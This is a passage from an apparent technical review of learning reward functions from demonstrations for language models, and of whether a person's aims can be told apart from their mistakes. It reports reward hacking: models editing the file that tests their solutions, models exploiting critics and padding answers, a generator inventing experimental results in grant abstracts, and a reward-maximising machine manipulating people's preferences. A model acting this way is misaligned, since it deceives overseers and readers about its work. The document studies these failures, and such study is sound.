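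- The examples may omit the reasoning. If a model writes hidden reasoning z before its answer y, the probability of the answer is Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z), summed over every possible chain of reasoning. Fine-tuning can't compute that sum from questions and answers alone. Reinforcement learning can sample chains and reward those that end in a correct answer, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1 did with programs that check mathematics and code. Zeng and colleagues note that a version trained only on such rewards mixed languages in its text, and that later stages of training on examples and preferences addressed this.
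- The environment may respond. A model that calls a search engine controls its query but not the results, so in general no policy can give whole exchanges the probabilities in the formula. The results also bring in information that the demonstrations lacked. Swamy and colleagues expect the two-stage route to have a larger advantage on long tasks of this kind, but they didn't test it.

### When examples were nearly enough

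A verifier can also supply information from outside the demonstrations, but a model may gain little from it. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial tasks about faulty training runs for AI models. Each task gives the model settings and log extracts, and the model has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit.

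They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 1,200 perfect demonstrations. Some versions also received 60 steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows average scores out of 1. The shifted tasks use wordings and variants held back from training.

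| Training | Hard tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The planned comparisons covered the tasks that involved calculations or interacting faults. Among these, GRPO after fine-tuning added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the shifted tasks (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68).

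The fine-tuned model could still have gained about 17 points on the hard tasks, but its remaining errors were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not fully solved, three separate attempts received identical scores. If all eight answers in a GRPO group score 0.75, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Sagtani and Garg offer this as a likely explanation but haven't yet tested it. They expect reinforcement learning to add more when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

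The result is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' argument that a second stage no longer has an advantage once the examples determine the right policy. Here there were about 40 flawless demonstrations for each of the 30 task types, far more guidance than a few thousand example answers can give about good conversation. The reinforcement learning was also brief, at 60 steps of 16 prompts each. That is 960 prompts, less than one pass through the training tasks, and the researchers used only one random seed.

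## Can a reward learned from example answers train a language model?

The implicit rewards in the previous section come from comparing two versions of one model. A developer can instead train a separate scorer to tell example answers from the model's own, and use its score as the reward, as GAIL and AIRL do in control tasks. This needs no verifier or human ratings, which makes it attractive for tasks where good examples are plentiful but no program can grade the answers, such as writing grant proposals, poems and replies on technical forums.

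Fine-tuning can use the same examples, but a model trained against a score can also develop its own reasoning, which the examples often leave out. However, a learned score measures how closely an answer resembles the examples, so a bad answer that resembles a good one can score well.

### Raising one score and lowering the other

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, look for the reward r whose best policy, π\*, makes the example answers most probable. The gradient has the same form as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with ∇r in place of feature counts:

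(1/β) × (average of ∇r over the example answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and ∇r is the direction in the reward model's parameters that raises an answer's score fastest. Each update raises the scores of the example answers and lowers those of the policy's own.

Finding π\* exactly after every update would take too long, so the method uses the current policy instead, as GAIL does. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and then the reward model and the policy each take one training step.

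For the student's message about a late assignment, suppose 80% of the example answers are polite apologies, 15% are curt excuses and 5% are off the subject, while the untrained model gives these kinds of answer 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. If each kind has its own score, the first update changes the three scores in proportion to the differences between the examples' shares and the model's, which are +0.60, −0.35 and −0.25. These differences shrink as training shifts the model towards polite apologies, and they reach zero when the model's shares match those of the examples.

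### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues presented their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), at the ICML conference in 2026. It uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic (their name for the discriminator), it receives the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's.

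A critic that scores answers one at a time gives a noisier reward as the policy improves, because its judgments become guesses once the policy's answers look like the expert's. A critic that is given both answers can compare them, and it can also declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so choosing an answer has a higher expected reward than a tie only when the choice has more than a 55% chance of being right. The policy earns 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. An answer as good as the expert's can therefore earn a steady 0.6, instead of 1 or 0 at random. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie on around 70% of pairs.

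The policy can also exploit a critic that forgets. Once the critic learns to detect one trick, the policy switches to another, and eventually the critic forgets the first trick and it works again. RARO therefore takes half of the critic's training pairs from a replay buffer, which stores all the policy's past answers. In a test on mathematics problems, removing the buffer made the critic's reward swing widely after about 300 steps, until the critic called everything a tie and learning stopped.

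The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the same examples and with reinforcement learning from a verifier. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of varied mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each new poem with the published poem the prompt was based on.

| Task and measure | Model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
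|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the original | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | None exists |

On Countdown, much of the gain comes from having more tokens to reason with. The RARO model tried one combination after another and noted which were too high or too low. It solved 33.1% of problems with 256 tokens for this search and 61.3% with 4,096. The fine-tuned model, which answers directly, stayed at 40.7%.

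RARO came closer to the verifier on Countdown than on DeepMath, probably because checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The DeepMath critic still learned something about correctness. When Cai and colleagues used it to choose among 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

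### A judge that scores one answer

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler design called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The discriminator, or judge, is a separate language model that can be much larger than the policy, which the paper calls the generator. The judge receives a question and one answer, without any reasoning or a second answer for comparison. It outputs one token, A for a reference answer (the paper's term for an example answer) or B for a generated one. The generator's only reward is the probability the judge assigns to A.

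Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to each prompt, usually eight, with reasoning before each answer.
2. Answers in the wrong format earn zero, and the judge never receives them. This keeps stray reasoning out of its input.
3. The judge scores the remaining answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the average for their prompt. A KL penalty holds the generator near its starting point.
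4. The judge trains to label reference answers A and generated answers B. It skips this update when its recent accuracy is above a threshold, such as 75%, because a judge that gets too far ahead gives the generator little to learn from.

As in GAIL, the ideal judge's score for an answer is the answer's share of the references divided by the sum of its shares of the references and the generator's output. In the late-assignment example, polite apologies start with a score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, curt excuses with 0.23 and off-topic answers with 0.14. If the generator matches the references exactly, all three kinds of answer score 0.5.

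Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks that have verifiers, but hid the verifiers from RAL to measure how well the judge replaced them. In the multiplication task, a generator with 0.6 billion parameters multiplies two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, a generator with 1.7 billion parameters writes a Countdown solution into a small Python program. In the third task, a generator with 8 billion parameters works out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that writes the molecule's structure as a line of text.

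| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge's score × verifier's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the size of the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The larger judges had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. The Countdown-Code column shows average reward, where a readable but wrong solution earns 0.2. The other columns show accuracy.

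On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL with a large judge did as well as training with the verifier. Its small leads are within the margins of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines. They also reported each method's best result on the evaluation questions, which slightly inflates all the scores. Still, training on a score learned from reference answers brought a 0.6-billion-parameter model to about 95% accuracy on four-digit multiplication.

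Fine-tuning failed at multiplication because the references contain only the products. The fine-tuned model had to write an eight-digit product with no working, so its score of 0.005 mostly reflects the missing reasoning. A formula needs less working because it is mainly a count of atoms, and on that task fine-tuning beat every other method by a wide margin. A developer with those 18,000 examples would have no reason to use RAL. As in Sagtani and Garg's tests on faulty training runs, direct imitation of good examples was hard to beat.

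RAL also beat the verifier on chemical formulas, 0.816 to 0.679. The verifier gives every wrong formula a score of zero, so the generator learns nothing from a batch of eight wrong answers. The judge tended to give higher scores to formulas that were only a few atoms out, which may have given the generator a signal when it was getting closer.

Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code. Generators trained with the smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the generator came close to the verifier's result, and with the 32-billion-parameter judge, it matched that result within 4,000 steps. The 32-billion-parameter judge was about 19 times the size of the generator.

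### What happens if the judge stops learning?

Instead of training a judge, a developer could ask an existing model which answers look real. Bou and colleagues tried this with abstracts of research papers. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the prompt asked only for a plausible abstract, without naming the field. When they kept training the judge, nearly all the generator's abstracts became biomedical, and they were about as varied at the end as at the start.

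For comparison, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, showing it a real abstract beside each generated one and telling it that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end of training 125 of 128 generated abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Haiku had picked such abstracts as the real ones, but it classed them as not biomedical when asked in a separate prompt. The two judges also differed in size, inputs and scoring method, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to keeping the judge fixed.

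*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that allows a cleaner comparison. Despite the title, language models wrote the demonstrations. PARED's discriminator uses only eight measurements of each answer: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, five topic proportions, and length. An engineer can read the weight on each measurement. Training with PARED after fine-tuning raised the win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%, as judged by another language model.

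That version refitted the discriminator as the policy changed. When the discriminator was fitted once and then frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate fell to 58.1%. Answers grew longer because the frozen discriminator gave positive weights to length and its square, and so tended to favour longer answers, even ones far longer than the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the measurements, the frozen and refitted versions did about equally well, so refitting mattered mainly because the policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers.

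### Grant abstracts that experts can't pick out

In their last test, Bou and colleagues used a task with no verifier. The generator had to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from its title. It had 32 billion parameters, its judge had 235 billion, and they trained on about 20,000 real titles and abstracts. Evaluators then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract, and tried to pick out the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real abstract by mistake, so 50% would mean they did no better than guessing. The human evaluators all held or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field.

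| Source of the abstract | Five language models fooled | Human experts fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator after RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Generator before RAL | 4% or less | 44% |
| Generator after fine-tuning instead | 4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The comparison with the untrained generator matters most, because that generator already fooled the experts 44% of the time. The trained generator's rate was 11 points higher, but its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 64%, and the 44% is also uncertain, so the true gain with human readers could be much smaller. The language models' results, however, clearly show that training made the abstracts harder to detect.

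The RAL generator's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol and the other commercial models is weak evidence that it writes better science. Those models had only a title and an instruction, while RAL's generator had trained against thousands of real abstracts. Even before training, the generator fooled the experts more often than the far more capable commercial models did, so success on the test seems to depend more on avoiding recognisable writing habits than on scientific ability.

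### When does resemblance force correctness?

If every reference is correct, a generator that matched the references exactly for every question would also be correct. In practice, the generator only has to match the features that the judge can detect, so its answers can still be wrong. For example, 4,821 × 7,306 equals 35,222,226, but a judge that checks only the size of the product and its last digit would give 35,222,236 the same score.

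Bou and colleagues suggest that training overcomes this by itself. Once all the generator's answers have the right size and last digit, those features no longer separate them from the references, so the judge has to learn a subtler difference. Their results on judge size fit this explanation, since a more capable judge can learn more of these differences.

But the judge in these experiments had other help. On Countdown-Code, its instructions stated the rules for a valid solution, and on multiplication they described the references as exact products. It may also have memorised some of the products, because training went through the 20,000 questions about 19 times (3,000 steps of 128 prompts). A judge that has memorised the right answers is useful for training, but that doesn't show it has learned what makes an answer good.

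Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an answer key contributes. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from examples that include the reasoning, and its discriminator can score individual steps. They labelled the expert's reasoning good, along with any attempt by the model that reached the expert's final answer, and labelled the model's other attempts bad. With these labels, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 56% of school mathematics problems. Without the comparison of final answers, it solved 31%, and the correlation between reward and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18.

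The main result of Fanconi and colleagues, that R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, therefore depends on a check very like a verifier's. They also chose the best of three spacings for the scores in each combination, and scoring only the end of the answer worked best in seven of the nine. The step-level scores were more useful for finding mistakes. When they planted an error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the error up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

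Rewarding resemblance alone was much less effective in a test on bug fixes. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on programs with errors and the repairs people had made. When the reward came only from the discriminator, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but not to fix more bugs. The size of an edit is easy to see, but checking whether a repair works requires tracing or running the program.

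The same group tried a discriminator alone on Countdown-Code, and the model barely improved at the arithmetic, although RAL's judge had succeeded on the same kind of task. RAL's largest judge was about ten times the size of this discriminator, its instructions stated the rules, and a program had checked every reference. Each of these differences could explain the gap, because each would make correctness easier for a judge to detect, but the experiments don't separate them. The results suggest that a learned reward favours correct answers only as far as its judge can recognise them.

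### Style and invention

A discriminator that can't check what matters can still use many other differences to tell the model's answers from the examples. Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole stories relied mostly on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short as the model adjusted to the discriminator. Training was steadier when they gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of resemblance count, and PARED makes that decision more openly by using eight measurements.

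Rewarding a generator for grant abstracts that resemble real ones also rewards it for inventing results. Real abstracts often describe preliminary results, so the trained generator learned to describe some too. One of its abstracts, about acute kidney injury, reports that a treatment had already worked in mice and had outperformed a leading drug candidate. The generator had received only a title and had no such experiments to draw on. This abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human experts, but no applicant could honestly submit it.

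A judge can penalise an invented result only if it has some information about the real ones. Bou and colleagues propose giving the actual results to both the generator and the judge. The judge could then compare claims with evidence, although it would still have to learn to use that comparison.

Rewarding resemblance to the references can also penalise good answers. Many Countdown problems have several solutions, and a correct one in an unusual form can score lower because it looks less like a reference. An answer better than all the references can also score poorly, because the judge can learn to recognise it as generated. A generator may still improve on inconsistent references, but the reward does not encourage it to surpass the best of them.

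### When the references are flawed

If a tenth of the demonstrations contain a fault, a perfect imitator would reproduce it a tenth of the time. Damani and colleagues tested this on a version of Countdown-Code in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its solution. They left this cheating in 10% of the demonstrations.

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the discriminator's score by the verifier's, which is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 otherwise, so an answer scores well only if it passes and looks like a demonstration. When they fine-tuned a model and then trained it on the verifier alone, it cheated on more than 96% of problems, even with a KL penalty. With VARL it cheated on 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

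The formula for the ideal judge helps explain this. If 10% of the references cheat and 90% of the model's answers do, a cheating answer scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one scores 0.9, so training strongly pushes the model to cheat less. As it cheats less, the two scores converge, reaching 0.5 when the model also cheats 10% of the time. The formula explains the fall from 96% to 10%, but not the further fall to 1%. If most of the references had cheated, the same mechanism would have encouraged cheating.

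VARL also avoids the trouble with bug fixes. Tests check whether a repair works, so the discriminator only has to reward repairs that look like a person's. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. Training on the tests alone also produced accurate programs, but the model often rewrote them from scratch. Where even a partial verifier exists, using it to check correctness looks safer than relying on a discriminator to judge both correctness and resemblance to human work.

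Reference answers can also be correct but unbalanced. Collections of safe answers cover common dangers well and rare ones poorly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses this with a method called DR-IRL. It learns separate reward models from a balanced set of demonstrations covering seven categories of harm, then adjusts the rewards to the difficulty of each task. Cheng and colleagues report that DR-IRL beat every method they compared it with on safety while keeping the models useful. Balancing the categories corrects how often each danger appears, but the reward still depends on whether the demonstrated answers were right.

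### Cost, and knowing when to stop

Training a second model takes extra time and computation. RARO's steps took 15% longer than training with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn the task before its judgments are useful. RAL's judges add much more computation when they are many times larger than the generator, although the developer can discard the judge after training.

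Training the two models against each other is also hard to keep stable. In poetry, RARO's rewards and the quality of the poems both oscillated, though quality rose overall. The rate at which RAL's grant abstracts fooled evaluators also rose and fell repeatedly, even with a replay buffer and a judge whose scoring changed only gradually. R-AIRL was least stable when it scored every token. With that setup, one model with 7 billion parameters solved 38% of school mathematics problems, compared with 86% when R-AIRL scored only the end of the answer.

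The reward doesn't show which stage training has reached. When the judge's accuracy is 50%, the answers may match the references, or the judge may no longer detect the differences. Fanconi and colleagues found that in some runs the learned reward rose but accuracy on new questions didn't. Cai and colleagues used a verifier for mathematics and GPT-5's scores for poetry to choose which version of a model to keep. A developer with neither would need people to read the answers at least occasionally, and to check more than whether they look real.

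## Can a person's aims be told apart from their mistakes?

The earlier results on how much behaviour reveals assumed that the learner knows how rational the expert is and has to infer only the reward. With a real person, the learner has to infer both. A driver who takes the river road every Friday may like the river or may misjudge the traffic, and the record of routes is the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how well the person pursues the reward, such as skill, habit, false beliefs and bias. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner the complete policy, π = p(R), but neither p nor R. The learner can therefore already predict what the person would do in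 every state. Any pair that produces π is a possible explanation of the person's behaviour.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

This planner is an absurd account of a person, but we can't rule it out from the behaviour. For a driver who always takes route A, the paper's constructions give three "degenerate" pairs.

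| Pair | What the planner does | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the route with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the route with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Takes A whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy pair looks sensible when there is only one choice each morning. In longer tasks it is as odd as the others, because it treats every action as rewarding in itself. It implies, for example, that a chess player who blunders away a queen wanted to make exactly that move.

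All three pairs predict the same behaviour, so the theorem doesn't prevent prediction or imitation, and a behaviour cloner doesn't need to choose between the pairs. The choice matters when a machine pursues the inferred reward with a better planner of its own. Under the greedy pair's reward, the machine takes A. Under the anti-greedy pair's reward, it always avoids A, and under the indifferent pair's reward, it has no reason to prefer any route.

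A learner that knows the planner can narrow down the reward by watching the expert in other environments. This may not help when the planner is unknown, because the policy π can already include what the driver would do on ice or after a road closure, and the degenerate pairs reproduce those choices too.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's is–ought problem, which is that facts don't imply what ought to be the case without some further premise. The driver's behaviour is a fact, while the reward specifies what the machine ought to bring about. In a Bayesian calculation, the further premise is the prior over planners. Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and two possible planners, one that always picks the better route and one that always picks the worse. The machine assigns a 99% probability to the first planner and considers the driver equally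 likely to prefer either route. After the driver takes A, it assigns a 99% probability to the driver preferring A. If the driver takes A on a thousand more mornings, that probability stays at 99%, because it comes entirely from the assumption about the planner.

### How much could a wrong reward cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine that has to act while every reward remains possible. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

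The machine can't do well under both a reward R and its negative. Let V_max and V_min be the best and worst expected returns under R, and let V be the machine's own return. Its regret under R is V_max − V. Under −R, the best possible return is −V_min and the machine gets −V, so its regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add to V_max − V_min, so at least one is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst returns gives the result.

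With two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, the widest gap is 2. A machine that always takes A risks a regret of 2, and one that tosses a coin between the routes risks 1, so a machine can reach the bound here but can't beat it. The bound describes the worst case, not how badly a machine would usually do, and any assumption that excludes the worst rewards would improve the bound.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

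When many hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. This preference, Occam's razor, overcomes many impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann make the stronger claim that it fails to separate a person's aims from their mistakes.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity. The argument about degenerate pairs goes as follows:

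1. Take the simplest pair that produces π. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output π. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A program that outputs π needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, it wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever action π would take and adds a search for the highest reward.
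3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.

If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took 200, a degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits.

Negating both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every sensible account of a person's behaviour, another fits equally well, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against those wants.

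The two minus signs may not make the program any longer, in which case a simplicity prior can't rule out the mirror image. Code that minimises a penalty is as short as code that maximises a reward, so the shortest program for a sensible person could take either form. If the minus signs did add length, even a small difference would matter. In the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits would make the mirror image about a thousand times less likely.

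The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which the steps above add at most c bits, for some c that seems small. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement is mild, because any ordinary language has short code for a minus sign and for finding a maximum.

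Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A penalty on running time counts against the greedy pair, which runs π once for every route it considers, but not against the indifferent pair, which runs π only once. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner leaves at least one of these pairs, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the greedy construction in some states and the indifferent one in others.

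### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

The degenerate pairs are short, but favouring simplicity misleads the learner only if the reasonable pair is noticeably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with qualitative arguments. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and remark that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

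They start with how much a reasonable pair has to specify. In a 2004 experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Almost everyone would call this a mistake, known as anchoring. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of the mistake for each person and product, and account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In the greedy and indifferent pairs the person never errs, and in the anti-greedy pair the person errs by the same amount at every step.

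Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to separate aims from mistakes, because people disagree about what is a mistake. A 1984 study found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rationality. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. Any division into aims and mistakes would therefore partly reflect who made it and when. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for making the division.

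These arguments differ in strength. The amount of detail shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is also complex. If brains pursue goals with limited means, that program might itself contain the goals and the limits, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The long failure to find a procedure is also weak evidence, since physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

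Disagreement about mistakes is harder to answer. Even a perfect and very short program for a brain wouldn't label which parts are aims and which are errors. If someone checks the front door twice every night, the program would be the same whether the second check is a bias or something the person values. The conjecture remains open, but even if it is false, the mirror image of the reasonable pair is still about as short as the pair itself.

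### The "easy" version of the problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering a case with unlimited data and computing power. The machine receives a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

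Even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic that person, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, is not enough. To save the commuter time, a machine needs to know which trips on the slower routes B and C were mistakes and which had a purpose, such as visiting a parent. Testing the model on new data can't settle this, because the two explanations, mistake and purpose, predict the same routes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than "an afterthought".

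He grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. The helicopter and the Google Maps routes are examples. He doubts that such models would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread much further. He also expects that describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour.

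### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias, while a preference for simple explanations is too weak. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a modest set of assumptions between these two would let a learner infer the rest from data.

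Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answers an objection from a commenter called Veedrac that simplicity may not distinguish two abstract pairs, but might still distinguish a physical person who competently seeks good outcomes from one who incompetently seeks bad ones. Armstrong replies that having preferences is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. People find one interpretation of each other natural because evolution gave them similar mechanisms for empathy. "Thor is angry" likewise seems a simpler account of lightning than electromagnetism, but only to a mind that already understands anger. A machine without those mechanisms for empathy could watch every video feed and conclude that people are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it wouldn't be wrong.

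The theorem doesn't establish that last step. Behaviour alone can't establish what someone prefers, but there could still be a fact about what they prefer, for example in how their brain represents goals. Either way, a developer who wants the ordinary human interpretation has to give the machine something beyond behaviour.

Telling a person's aims apart from their mistakes may require simpler assumptions than it seems. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* points out that a short rule can specify a very long reward function, because the rule can refer to details of the person's mind. The rule only has to work for humans, so it can rely on facts about how humans think.

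Researchers already use normative assumptions, though they usually call them something else. Rawat and Rust describe cases where the reward is treated as known, such as a player who serves and earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. With suitable restrictions, the player's choices then reveal their beliefs, including false ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares assumptions of different strengths. If the learner assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks to zero with practice, it can find the person's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can also estimate the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers the assumed level of rationality wherever bias seems likely, which requires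 someone or something to judge where bias is likely.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a more general assumption called resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and attention. A driver who takes A out of habit, for example, avoids the effort of planning a route every morning. Under this assumption, the learner can give more weight to choices made after long thought. The assumption also makes the anti-greedy driver implausible, since nobody would put scarce effort into finding the worst route. The greedy planner needs hardly any thought, so the assumption does less to rule it out, and the learner also needs limits on which rewards are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining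 biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

The choice of assumption also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement persuades the driver to switch to route C. The driver may now want C, or may still want A, with the advertisement having overridden that preference. The switch is consistent with both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine maximising its estimate of the reward could raise that estimate by instilling a preference that is easy to satisfy. If it models the person as irrational, it can also raise the estimate by taking control of the person's choices.

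### Evidence from words, brains and experiments

People can tell the machine what they want, but speaking is also behaviour. An honest driver who prefers route A says "I like route A", and so does a driver who wants the opposite of everything and gets everything backwards. The statement becomes useful once the machine assumes that people usually mean what they say. Stated regret can help in the same way, because "I should have taken B" marks a choice as a mistake. Neither assumption always holds, since people praise presents they dislike, and someone who regrets every decision gives the machine little information. The machine could ask people which of their statements to trust, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people are partly blind to their own biases.

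Looking inside the mind could provide better evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which would make sense in either of two cases:

- She wants the money and calculates from the cards that she will probably win.
- She wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and infers from his confidence that he has the better hand.

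The action is the same, but the calculations differ, so an observer who could read the calculations would know what Alice wants. If Alice were a computer program, the observer would have to trust that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" represents Bob's behaviour. A human brain has no such labels, so scientists would first have to establish what each pattern of activity represents.

An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial and error which option is best, and an observer who sees the choices but not their outcomes. Suppose a driver chooses between route A, which goes well on 80% of mornings, and route B, which goes well on 60%, but remembers half of the good mornings as bad. The routes then seem to go well 40% and 30% of the time. An unbiased driver with the same initial beliefs, on roads where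 those are the true figures, would choose in the same way, so no method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which driver made them.

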